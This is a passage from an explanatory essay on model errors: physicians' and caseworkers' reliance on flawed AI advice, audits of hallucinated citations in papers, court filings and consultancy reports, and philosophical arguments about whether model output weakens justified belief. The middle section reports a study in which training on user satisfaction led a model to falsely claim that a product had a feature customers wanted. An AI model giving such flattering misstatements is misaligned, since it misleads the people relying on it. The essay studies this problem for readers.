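Physicians may also defer more to a model when they see its suggestion before forming their own judgment, as they did in research described in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics. That might partly explain why the kidney specialists, who answered first, seemed to resist bad advice so well. But the dermatology physicians also answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers. Researchers have since tested possible remedies, including accuracy ratings in *Mitigating Automation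 Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* and different styles of explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*.

### When does advice help on balance?

Suppose correct advice raises a professional's accuracy by *g* percentage points compared with no advice, and wrong advice lowers it by *l* points. If a share *e* of the advice is wrong, the average change in accuracy is

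(1 − *e*) · *g* − *e* · *l*

This is positive as long as

*e* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

If correct advice adds 10 points and wrong advice subtracts 28, advice helps on average when it is wrong less than about 26% of the time (10/38), and does harm when it is wrong more often.

This is only an illustration. The 28-point loss per flawed case is inferred from the Pakistani trial, which compared wrong advice with correct advice. Physicians who received wrong advice also missed the benefit of correct advice, so the 28 points are the sum of *g* and *l*. If *g* is 10, *l* is only 18, and the limit rises to 36%.

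We can use the dermatology study's counts to calculate both the gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice for the same group of physicians. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, and in those, correct answers rose from 473 to 577, a gain of 16 percentage points. In the 92 decisions where it was wrong, correct answers fell from 48 to 31, a loss of 18 percentage points.

| | Gain from correct advice | Loss from wrong advice | Highest error rate at which advice helps |
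|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10 | 28 | 26% |
| Illustration, with 28 as the combined gap | 10 | 18 | 36% |
| Dermatology study | 16 | 18 | 47% |

The physicians improved overall because CORA's error rate in these decisions was 12.5%, far below its limit. But the study had no separate group without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question twice.

No single limit on the model's error rate suits every profession, or even every physician, because the gain and the loss both depend on how well people do without help. Someone who always follows the advice will be right exactly as often as the model, so they benefit only if the model makes fewer errors than they would alone. Advice that is wrong 10% of the time would help a novice who is right half the time but hurt a specialist who is right 95% of the time. The error rate also has to come from the cases in which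 people ask for advice. If physicians turn to a model mainly when they are stuck, its error rate on routine cases may understate how often the advice they get is wrong.

### Who loses when the average rises

Suppose physicians use a model for 1,000 cases and its advice is wrong in 100 of them. Using the table's first set of numbers, correct advice would add 90 correct diagnoses and wrong advice would remove 28. A report of the average would show a gain of 62, or 6.2 percentage points. But the 28 patients who lose a correct diagnosis aren't among the 90 who gain one, and they would have been better off without the model.

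An average for each professional can also hide this. In the dermatology study, 37 of the 46 physicians improved and only one got worse, even though the group lost 23 correct answers.

The losses may also fall mainly on people whose problems are easy to diagnose. In the primary care study, the assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter. Physicians who did worst without the assistant gained 34.8 points from it, while those who did best showed no clear change.

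Cusacovich and colleagues rightly treat these comparisons as exploratory. They ranked the cases by how the unaided physicians had done on them, which exaggerates the differences for both the hardest and the easiest cases. If unaided physicians happened to do badly on a case, it counted as hard, and the assisted physicians then looked better by comparison. Some difference of this kind would still be expected, because a physician who is nearly always right has little room to improve with advice and a lot of room to get worse.

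Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. A trial could show a net gain even if the model's advice helped clinicians catch ten rashes they would have missed but caused them to miss one blood clot in the lung.

### Caseworkers, officials, judges and lawyers

The best comparable experiment outside medicine tested caseworkers who help low-income families apply for food assistance. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each about the program's rules. Of these caseworkers, 31 were randomly chosen to work without suggestions. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels, from 53% to 100%. The experiment therefore had planted errors as well as the unaided group that the trial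 in Pakistan lacked.

Unaided caseworkers got 49% of the questions right. Those with the best chatbots, which were 96–100% accurate, scored 27 points higher. Those with the worst chatbots, which were wrong 27–47% of the time, scored 8 points higher than unaided caseworkers. That error rate is above the 26% limit in the illustration, but the caseworkers still gained on average because their unaided scores were so low.

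Wrong chatbot suggestions did a great deal of harm on individual questions, cutting caseworkers' accuracy on the easiest ones by two thirds compared with the unaided group. Caseworkers also failed to use much of the good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, well above the unaided group's 22% but far below what they would have scored by copying every suggestion. Once chatbots were about 90% accurate, further gains in their accuracy improved the caseworkers' accuracy only a little.

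The evidence on government officials comes from ordinary AI assistance, without planted errors. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The AI suggested topics to investigate and drafted questions for the worker and the employer. Staff rated it highly, and their work with it was much better than past work on such claims. But colleagues in the same trial who worked without the AI did just as well and just as fast, so the improvement over past work doesn't show that the AI helped.

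A much larger study involved 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that researchers gave some of them JudgeGPT, a GPT-4-based assistant that searches Pakistani laws and rulings, and trained them to use and check it. Districts with a moderate share of trained judges resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and the appeal rate fell slightly. Access without the targeted training had little effect. The trained judges used the assistant more for editing and summarizing, and asked it fewer of the broad legal questions on which models are most likely to hallucinate.

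These results are encouraging for the courts as a whole, but they don't show what a judge does when JudgeGPT gives a wrong answer. Not every bad ruling would lead to an appeal, particularly if the losing side couldn't afford a lawyer.

No published experiment seems to have planted errors in a model's advice to practicing lawyers or analysts. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the New York court system's rules on AI and argues that the legal system substitutes process for evidence. Courts tell lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully and independently, but that instruction doesn't show how many errors a careful lawyer would catch. Most of the evidence about lawyers comes from court cases in which they failed to catch invented references.

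## How many invented references and facts have entered papers, court filings and official reports?

A court usually learns that a reference is invented only when a judge or an opponent looks it up, so court cases can't show how common invented references are. Scientific papers allow a better estimate, because public databases list most academic work and a program can search them for millions of titles. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers this way. They estimate that the collections they studied gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, a figure they consider conservative.

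### How the audit counted references that don't exist

The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The first three hold preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. PubMed Central holds journal articles, mostly in medicine and biology.

The program searched for each reference's title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It accepted close matches so that a small spelling mistake wouldn't make a reference count as missing. This step matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed items that probably weren't academic and corrected titles that the program had misread, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar for the rest. They accepted a title if they found a clear record of it or if several papers had cited it consistently.

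Some of the remaining references were real but had no match because of formatting problems or obscure sources. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier share as the normal error rate and count only the excess as hallucinated.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 in every 10,000 references had no match before chatbots and 89 have none now. The estimate would be 39 hallucinated references per 10,000, or 0.39%, which is the actual estimate for arXiv in August 2025. The method can't identify which 39 of the 89 are hallucinated, so each unmatched reference would have a 44% chance of being one.

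| Collection | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month | Earlier publications by the last author, compared with similar papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 62% fewer |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 63% fewer |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 73% fewer |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 27% fewer |

The total for 2025 assumes that the trends up to August continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the August number comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked only a random tenth of recent papers, so the six-digit total is only approximate.

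The audit's estimate is probably too low, though. An invented title that several authors had copied could pass the Google Scholar step as real. The audit also ignores real papers that don't support the claims authors cite them for, a problem that Zhao and colleagues believe is more common and harder to detect. Databases take time to add new publications, so some recent references may be real but unmatched, which would make the estimate too high. But missing references were also more common in papers whose wording showed signs of AI use, which delays alone wouldn't easily explain.

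The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people first used chatbots to polish their writing and turned to them for references once AI search tools and research assistants appeared.

### Which papers contain them, and who gets the credit

The social sciences and computer science had the highest rates of invented references. In most cases the invented references were scattered among real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This suggests many authors accept a few suggested references without checking them, and papers written wholly by a chatbot account for little of the problem.

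Single authors and small teams had higher rates of invented references than large teams. The last author on papers with invented references, who in many fields is the senior researcher, also tended to have published much less before 2023 than their counterparts on similar papers. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar, much like the beginners who missed a chatbot's errors in statistics. These last authors have since become more productive, and by 2025 they were publishing about as much as the comparison group.

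Many of the invented papers also have invented authors. Where the names matched real researchers, those researchers had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those cited in comparable real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. One would expect a program that predicts likely text to favour prominent names, since they appear most often in its training data. The real references in these papers also leaned towards well-known researchers, so the effect on who gets credit may extend well beyond the invented references.

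### How much moderators and journals caught

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions with the help of automated tools. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found a much higher rate of hallucinated references than in accepted ones, reaching 2.2% by August 2025. Still, an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references passed moderation. The moderators may not have noticed all of the other 21.2%, because they don't routinely audit reference lists and often reject manuscripts for other faults.

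Journal review also missed most hallucinated references. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Rates were lower in the most influential journals and higher in the least influential, with no clear trend in between.

Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, found hallucinated citations in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had published after peer review. About half of those papers seemed to be AI-generated or to involve heavy AI use.

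### What the court databases count

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, the most widely cited list of court cases involving hallucinated material. It had 2,334 entries on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The list generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, which is usually an invented citation but can be a false quotation or another kind of AI-generated argument. A few exceptions are decisions that discuss an unconfirmed allegation of AI use.

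The list therefore counts court decisions rather than invented citations, so *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case involving six made-up decisions, is a single entry. The list omits filings that nobody checked and decisions that courts never published. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves.

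The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The latest figures may still rise, because Charlotin is probably still finding older cases. The list grew by 879 entries between 17 May and 23 November, while the quarterly figures imply only about 700 cases for that period.

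British counts are smaller and use broader criteria. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors and related false citations. Lee, a barrister, classes 64% of the entries under people or companies without a lawyer and 18% under lawyers and law firms. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of at least 25 affected cases in 2026. That count includes undisclosed AI use, so some cases may contain no invented law. In one, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into the most "tear-jerking" statement it could write.

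### The prosecutor and the case that didn't exist

In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy for something he allegedly did at age 11. The written record of that decision cited a 2024 judgment called *R v J* three times. The boy's lawyers challenged the decision in the High Court, received the record in October, and found that the judgment did not exist.

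The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal principles she had listed weren't in that case either. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but said it made no difference to the outcome, because the principles were not wrong in law.

Judging the principles separately from their citation was a sensible way to decide the challenge, but it does not explain why a prosecutor relied on a source nobody had read when deciding whether to put a child on trial.

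The CPS had already admitted to citing hallucinated cases in an extradition appeal. It told the judge that the "operative cause" was a failure to verify them, according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. Managers then reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer and found no similar problems.

### Consultancies and governments

In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI. According to Going Concern, GPTZero examined the report's 45 citations and found that only five cited real sources accurately. Another 28 referred to real sources but reworded their titles or gave false details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace.

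GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but the organizations described in KPMG's report provided better evidence. The bank UBS, the National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that the report described their AI projects incorrectly. KPMG withdrew the report in 2026, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. Most of the citations were distorted versions of real sources, so a reader who checked only whether the sources existed could have missed the false descriptions.

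Other firms have had the same problem. AB magazine describes two reports that Deloitte had to amend and a 2025 study of loyalty programs that EY Canada recalled. An investigation had found that up to 60% of the EY study's references were hallucinated. The study also contradicted itself. Its summary valued the whole market for loyalty points at more than $200 billion, with 30–50% of the points unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at more than $200 billion.

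Fake citations have also appeared in government documents. Zhao and colleagues cite an article in *Science* about Trump administration officials playing down fake citations in a high-profile US government report on children's health. There seems to be no audit of official reports comparable to the one of scientific papers. One would be harder to do, because reports often cite web pages, internal documents and interviews that no database lists.

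### An invented citation doesn't prove that a model wrote it

People misremembered titles and garbled references long before chatbots, so the audit needed a baseline. An author can also copy an invented reference from someone else's paper without using a model. Lee warns that an entry in the British list doesn't prove that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly.

The judgment in the prosecutor's case doesn't mention AI or explain where *R v J* came from. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), *The Guardian* understands that the citation came from an AI summary in a web search, while the CPS has said only that the error arose from legal research on the internet. If *The Guardian* is right, the prosecutor may not have realized that she was reading a model's output. The CPS already had a policy against using AI for legal decisions, but such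 a policy is hard to follow when search engines place AI text above the links.

An admission is the strongest evidence that a model was responsible for an invented reference. Without one, investigators have to rely on patterns. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited 69,557 citations from ten models and found that invented ones tended to list fewer authors than real ones. Given one real and one invented citation, a program that looked only at their text rated the invented one as more suspicious about 88% of the time, or 83% when the citations came from a model it hadn't trained on. Such a program can help investigators decide which citations to check first, but it is far too unreliable to justify accusing someone of misconduct.

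### Duties, penalties and automatic checks

Courts have mostly avoided the problem of attribution by holding people responsible for what they file, whatever its origin. In June 2025 the High Court ruled in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of legislation and judgments. The court compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. It warned that penalties could range from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

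One US state has changed its court rules so that filings must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The accuracy requirement matters because a lawyer could confirm that a case exists without reading it.

Penalties are often modest. The judge in *Mata* fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the fake decisions and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also made up. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who was fined $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course, although the judge still granted part of his motion. Courts can also penalize people without a lawyer, who have no professional license to lose. A court in Maine dismissed one such person's complaint in 2023 and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees.

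There is little evidence that these measures work. Lee knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025 and had collected 100 entries by October 2026, despite the High Court's warning in between. Penalties may have contributed to the recent fall in Charlotin's figures, but the models improved over the same period, and nobody has compared similar courts with and without the new rules. In academic publishing, Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by He and Bu whose title includes the claim that journals' AI policies "fail to curb" the surge in AI-assisted writing. Those policies might still reduce invented references.

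Automatic checks look more promising because they don't depend on authors' honesty or care. Free Law Project, the nonprofit Hicks writes for, offers free tools that compare citations with court records. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* also found that when at least three models gave the same citation, it was correct 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% without that filter.

When few references are invented, even an accurate checker can give mostly false alarms. GPTZero describes its checker as more than 99% accurate. Suppose a checker catches 99% of invented references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. If 0.39% of references are invented, as on arXiv, then among 10,000 references it would catch about 39 invented ones and flag about 100 real ones, so roughly seven in ten of its warnings would be wrong. An editor can look up 139 references far more easily than 10,000, but a journal that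 automatically rejected flagged papers would turn away many careful authors.

Checks of this kind may also become less reliable if invented titles keep entering the databases. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of titles that papers cite but that don't match any real publication.

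## Why would this threaten knowledge itself, beyond the individual errors?

A student who guesses that the Treaty of Tordesillas dates from 1494 is right, but most philosophers would say the student doesn't know the date. To count as knowledge, a true belief also needs justification, such as good reasons or a dependable way of arriving at it. Language models could therefore weaken knowledge without making people's beliefs any less accurate, if they left people with worse grounds for those beliefs.

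The argument that they do so has four premises:

1. People who cannot check a source need it to signal when its support is weak.
2. Model output does not reliably carry that signal.
3. Users seldom supply the missing check.
4. Unsupported claims enter texts on which other people and later models rely.

The conclusion is that relying on models can leave even true beliefs poorly justified. The first three premises lead to this conclusion for anyone who asks a model a question, and the fourth extends it to people who have never used one. The argument also depends on the assumption, which some philosophers reject, that being right most of the time isn't enough for a source to justify a belief.

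### Do people need warnings from their sources?

People take most of what they know on trust. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) gives the example of structural engineers, who rely on established equations, and commuters, who rely on the engineers whenever they cross a bridge. Hila argues that this arrangement works only if people apply strict standards in their own field and keep judging whether sources in other fields deserve trust. Commuters can judge this without being able to check the equations, for example by reading a notice that the bridge has failed an inspection.

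Warnings from a model would be just as useful. Suppose a model gives a student 100 answers, 13 of them wrong, and the student has time to check 20. If every answer sounds equally sure, the student has to pick 20 at random and will catch two or three errors on average. If the model is just as accurate but hedges 20 of its answers, including 11 of the wrong ones, the student can check those 20 and catch 11 errors.

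Readers have less need for warnings when a source is more accurate. Few would want confidence ratings on dictionary definitions. A textbook's mistakes also look the same as the rest of its text, and Hila accepts that students get most of their abstract knowledge by trusting textbooks and teachers. So the objection that teachers, textbooks and experts also make mistakes does apply to the first premise, because it shows that people can learn from a source that gives no warnings.

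But an editor and often several teachers have read a textbook page before the student does, and the next edition can correct a mistake that one class finds. Developers test models too, but those tests measure the error rate on a sample of answers, and usually nobody has read the student's particular answer in advance. The first premise is therefore too strong, because people need either a warning or some assurance that someone has already checked. To find out how much prior checking matters, researchers could compare answers to the same questions from textbooks, teachers and models, counting errors the same way.

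*Bullshit Universities* argues that teachers are role models as well as sources of accurate information, and that students have to learn how to do things in order to learn facts. For example, a teacher who shows a class how to find the text of a treaty teaches students a way to check any source. *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* replies that people have learned from tools for centuries, and that critics compare chatbots with an ideal teacher whom large, impersonal universities don't provide. That is a fair reply for students who would otherwise get no answer, but it doesn't show that chatbots teach students to check what they are told.

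### Is model output "bullshit"?

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit as a fellow philosopher, Harry Frankfurt, defined it. A bullshitter pays no attention to the truth, unlike a liar, who keeps track of it in order to hide it. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that bullshit "need not be false". If the 2024 argument is right, it supports the second premise, because a speaker who ignores the truth has no reason to sound less sure when the evidence is weak.

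As Fisher (2024) explains, Hicks and colleagues distinguish "hard" bullshit, in which speakers intend to mislead people about what they themselves are doing, from "soft" bullshit, which involves no such intention. Fisher doubts that a program without a mind can be indifferent to truth, or can even say things. Wind that makes a "shhh" sound in the trees, for example, isn't asking for silence. Fisher therefore proposes a test that doesn't mention attitudes, under which a model is bullshitting if it answers a factual question without first assessing the answer for truth.

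In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described a summer garden party, laughing onlookers and a soaked, good-natured Major. A month later, its answer to the same question was that there was no record of the incident, though other users could still get it to invent one. Fisher concludes that models can bullshit but don't have to, since developers can make them check their output or look things up.

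Fisher's test is easier to apply than Frankfurt's, but passing it gives the user little assurance, because Fisher doesn't require the model to consult good sources. A model that looked up the treaty on a poor website and answered "1493" would pass. So refuting the bullshit thesis doesn't refute the second premise.

Another objection is that developers train models to be accurate. *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* calls generative AI "accuracy-driven" and accuses critics of confusing it with human intent. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured indifference instead of assuming it. They compared the probability *p* that a model gave to a statement's being true with its explicit claim *y*, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their bullshit index is

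BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

where *r* is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. If it calls the first two true and the others false, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it calls the first and last true and the middle two false, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. A consistent liar would also have a low index, because its claims would still depend on its probabilities, only in reverse. So would an honest model with bad information, which means that a low index doesn't show that a model's claims are true or well supported.

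In one experiment, a model helped customers choose between three products, and the researchers controlled what it knew about whether the cheapest one had a feature the customer wanted. When the model had no information about the feature, it said that the product had it 20.9% of the time. After training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction, it said so 84.5% of the time. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the training raised the rate of this claim from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's internal probabilities suggested that it had become less faithful in reporting the facts but not much more confused about them.

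These results come from Llama-3-8b, a small and old model, so they don't show how often current chatbots do this. But they count against both sides of the dispute. Indifference to truth and a drive for accuracy both depend on what developers reward, so neither is built into language models.

The second premise depends on whether users can tell from an answer how well supported it is. GPT-4's wording is only weakly related to its certainty, and Anthropic found confident guesses in Claude Opus 5, both of which support the premise. But when Google's Gemini 4 models abstain on questions they might get wrong, they give users the kind of warning they need, so the premise is becoming less true of whether a claim is correct. It may still hold for support, since a model can state a correct date and cite a nonexistent article with equal confidence. A good test would grade every claim in ordinary conversations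 with current models for both truth and support, then check whether the wording predicts either.

### Do users make up for the missing warnings?

In *Beware of botshit*, Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer (2024) shift attention from the model to the person using it. They define botshit as hallucinated content that a person uncritically uses for a task. They regard a model's output as "provisional knowledge" at best until someone uses it. If a student copies the correct treaty date and the invented article into an essay without checking either, only the article becomes botshit, but the third premise covers both.

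Hannigan and colleagues don't expect people to check everything. They ask how much accuracy matters for the task and how easily the user can verify the answer, which gives four ways of working with a chatbot:

| | Accuracy matters little | Accuracy is crucial |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to verify** | Augmented: asking what airport security could learn from casinos | Authenticated: planning a large investment in a new industry |
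| **Easy to verify** | Autonomous: routine tasks with little at stake | Automated: pre-approving loans, with a trained banker confirming each one |

This narrows the third premise. An investor could lose a great deal by not checking an answer, while a manager who wants ideas would lose little. Many beginners are in the investor's position, and they find answers hard to verify because the subject is new to them.

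There is good evidence that several important groups check too little. Learners reported few of a chatbot's errors, physicians did worse when the advice they received contained planted errors, and researchers published references that don't exist. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that calling the output bullshit makes matters worse in education by undermining efforts to reduce harm. In Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge favors teaching students how the systems work and how to question them. If such teaching succeeded, the third premise would no longer apply to those students.

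More accurate models could make the problem worse. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe an "accuracy paradox": the closer a system comes to factual authority, the more it may encourage false certainty and uncritical reliance. They support improving accuracy but object to treating it as the main measure of safety, which they believe data protection authorities in Britain and the European Union tend to do.

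Whether the paradox would leave people with more false beliefs depends on how careful they were to begin with. If a share *e* of answers is wrong and users catch a share *c* of the errors, they accept *e*(1 − *c*) wrong answers. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and its users respond by giving up checking altogether:

| | Errors accepted per 100 answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|
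| User who caught 15% of errors | 8.5 | 5 |
| User who caught 80% of errors | 2 | 5 |

A more accurate model helps someone who catches few errors, because they have little vigilance to lose, but it could leave a careful editor or physician worse off. Researchers could test this by giving people models of different accuracy for several months and recording how often they check the answers. The experiment with caseworkers varied a chatbot's accuracy, but each caseworker answered only 45 questions.

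Li, Yi and Chen argue more convincingly that accuracy tests miss some of the ways an answer can mislead. *Machine Bullshit* gives the example of saying that a fund "has demonstrated strong returns" while leaving out its high risks. A fact-checker would pass the sentence, but an investor who relied on it would have poor grounds for buying.

### Do unsupported claims spread?

The audit of scientific references leaves little doubt that the fourth premise is true to some extent, but it is harder to tell how much unsupported material enters the record. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published US news articles. That estimate counts articles with AI text rather than unsupported claims, and reporters may have checked much of the text.

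A model's false claims can reach an official body. Hannigan and colleagues describe a complaint KPMG made to the Australian Senate about a document, written by Google's Bard chatbot, that accused companies of involvement in scandals that never happened. Models can also pick up false claims from people. *Beyond Misinformation* (Shao, 2025) reports that Google's AI search summary presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees in computing.

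According to Shao, such errors get past checks because there is too much AI text for people to review, slightly wrong figures and plausible but false references are hard to spot, and automated fact-checkers can miss errors that depend on context or specialist knowledge.

Copied claims also make checking less useful. Suppose a reader finds the same date on three websites, each of which is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If all three copied the date from one model's answer, the chance is still one in ten, and the reader can't tell which case applies. Using several models doesn't fully solve this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which models asked to name prominent figures converged on the same small set of people, even in different languages. But models don't share all their errors, and in the citation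 study described earlier, references that at least three models gave were usually correct.

People spread unsupported claims too. Shao notes that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people sometimes treated preliminary results in preprints as conclusive. This means the number of unsupported claims matters, though it doesn't refute the fourth premise. Invented references were a small share of the total in the audit, and nobody seems to have made a comparable count of real references that don't support the claims they are cited for.

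The effect on later models is less certain. Hila warns of a loop in which people leave their reasoning to AI, so future models have less reliable material to learn from. Yet newer models have become more accurate on factual tests even as AI text has spread online, which suggests that developers have so far avoided or outweighed any such effect. Researchers could test whether later models repeat false claims that first appeared in one model's output more often than similar claims that never reached the web.

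### Can a reliable model pass on knowledge?

The conclusion could be false even if all four premises are true. The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs, a view called reliabilism. The believer doesn't have to know why the process works. A child who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing it is there without knowing anything about optics. In the same way, a student could learn the treaty's date from a sufficiently accurate model, even if neither the student nor the model could give a good reason for it. Marchal and colleagues similarly hold that AI systems don't need to understand the truth as long as they reliably track it.

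Hila accepts part of this. On Hila's account, models reliably transmit information that people have already reasoned through, but have no access to the reasons that support it. Hila compares this to what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls "animal knowledge", which a creature gets from dependable processes such as perception. Reflective knowledge also requires understanding the reasons. Hila argues that a society needs reliable transmission to spread what it knows, and reflective knowledge to establish and correct it. If too many people accept answers without the reasons, fewer will be able to notice when an answer is wrong.

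This explains the danger better than the bullshit thesis does, because it applies even to models that are nearly always right. But it doesn't show that the student fails to know the date. Hila says that only understanding the reasons produces knowledge, yet also that students inherit knowledge by trusting textbooks. Hila reconciles these claims by treating justification as something a community can hold, so students don't have to examine the evidence if historians have. A reliabilist can say the same about a model that accurately passes on the historians' conclusion.

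Hila's claim that models lack access to reasons also depends on the task. When a model writes out a mathematical proof, it gives the reasons, and a reader or a proof-checking program can test each step. The claim is more persuasive when a model gives a historical date, because training leaves no record of which documents supported that date.

Reliabilism has its own difficulty, called the generality problem, because it isn't clear what counts as "the process". A model might be right 99% of the time about famous treaties and 60% of the time about journal articles. If the process is "asking a model about a famous treaty", the student knows the date. If it is "asking a model", whether the student knows the date depends on the mix of questions. The same reply could therefore give the student knowledge of the date but not of the article, even though both claims sound equally certain. The student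 needs to tell them apart when deciding what to put in an essay, although Goldman's theory doesn't require this for knowledge.

Error rates for each kind of question people ask would show where models are reliable, but not whether reliability is enough for knowledge. They also wouldn't show how much reliability is enough, since Goldman's definition sets no minimum.

### Could people still know more overall?

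Many people who ask a model a question have no expert to ask, and Marchal and colleagues expect AI to broaden access to specialized knowledge. Suppose 1,000 tenants want to know whether their landlord can keep a deposit. Without a model, 300 have the right answer, 100 have a wrong one and 600 have no idea. If they all accept the answers of a model that is right 85% of the time, 850 will have the right answer and 150 a wrong one, which adds 50 false beliefs but 550 true ones.

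A reliabilist might count most of the new true beliefs as knowledge, while Hila would want to know whether the tenants understood the rule or had reason to trust the source. Either way, many of the tenants are better placed to get their deposits back. This can happen in practice, since even the caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots outscored those who worked unaided. But the 50 extra tenants with wrong answers are a real concern, because someone who is sure of a wrong answer probably won't ask a lawyer, as someone with no idea might.

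The objection is that people would be no better off without models, even though models can leave true beliefs poorly justified. This is consistent with all four premises, and it is probably right for most one-off questions.

Hila's main worry is that, in the long run, easy answers will reduce people's incentive to learn, leaving fewer who can find and correct errors. An experiment lasting an afternoon can't test that. Researchers would have to spend years following similar groups with different levels of access to models, then test them without a model on what they believe, what reasons they can give and whether they notice a wrong answer.

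## Do source retrieval, claim checking and abstention produce better-supported answers?

The systems developers build around models partly determine whether those models leave people with poorly justified beliefs. Retrieval gives a model documents to work from, a claim checker compares its answer with those documents, and abstention withholds answers that are probably wrong. Recent tests suggest that all three help, but also that a working link to a source is much weaker evidence for a claim than it seems.

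### How retrieval with citations works and fails

Suppose a student asks a search assistant about the Ebola vaccine the FDA approved in 2019. The assistant turns the question into search queries, and a search engine ranks pages by how well they match. The assistant then gives the model numbered passages from the best matches, along with the question and an instruction to cite. The model writes its answer token by token, including the passage numbers, which the assistant turns into links. Because the model generates these numbers the same way it generates the rest of the text, a cited passage may not support the sentence it is attached to.

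"Deep research" agents, which write long reports from many web pages, add more steps. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design in which one model summarizes the pages, another writes notes from the summaries, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone because each step can garble the information or lose its source.

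Retrieval can fail in four ways:

| What goes wrong | Example | Does the cited page back the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds the wrong document | "Only adults can get the vaccine", from the FDA's 2019 announcement. The FDA extended its approval to children in 2023. | Yes |
| The source is wrong | "The FDA approved it in 2018", from a travel blog with the wrong year | Yes |
| The model misreads the source | "The FDA approved it in November 2019", from a page that gives this date for the European approval | No |
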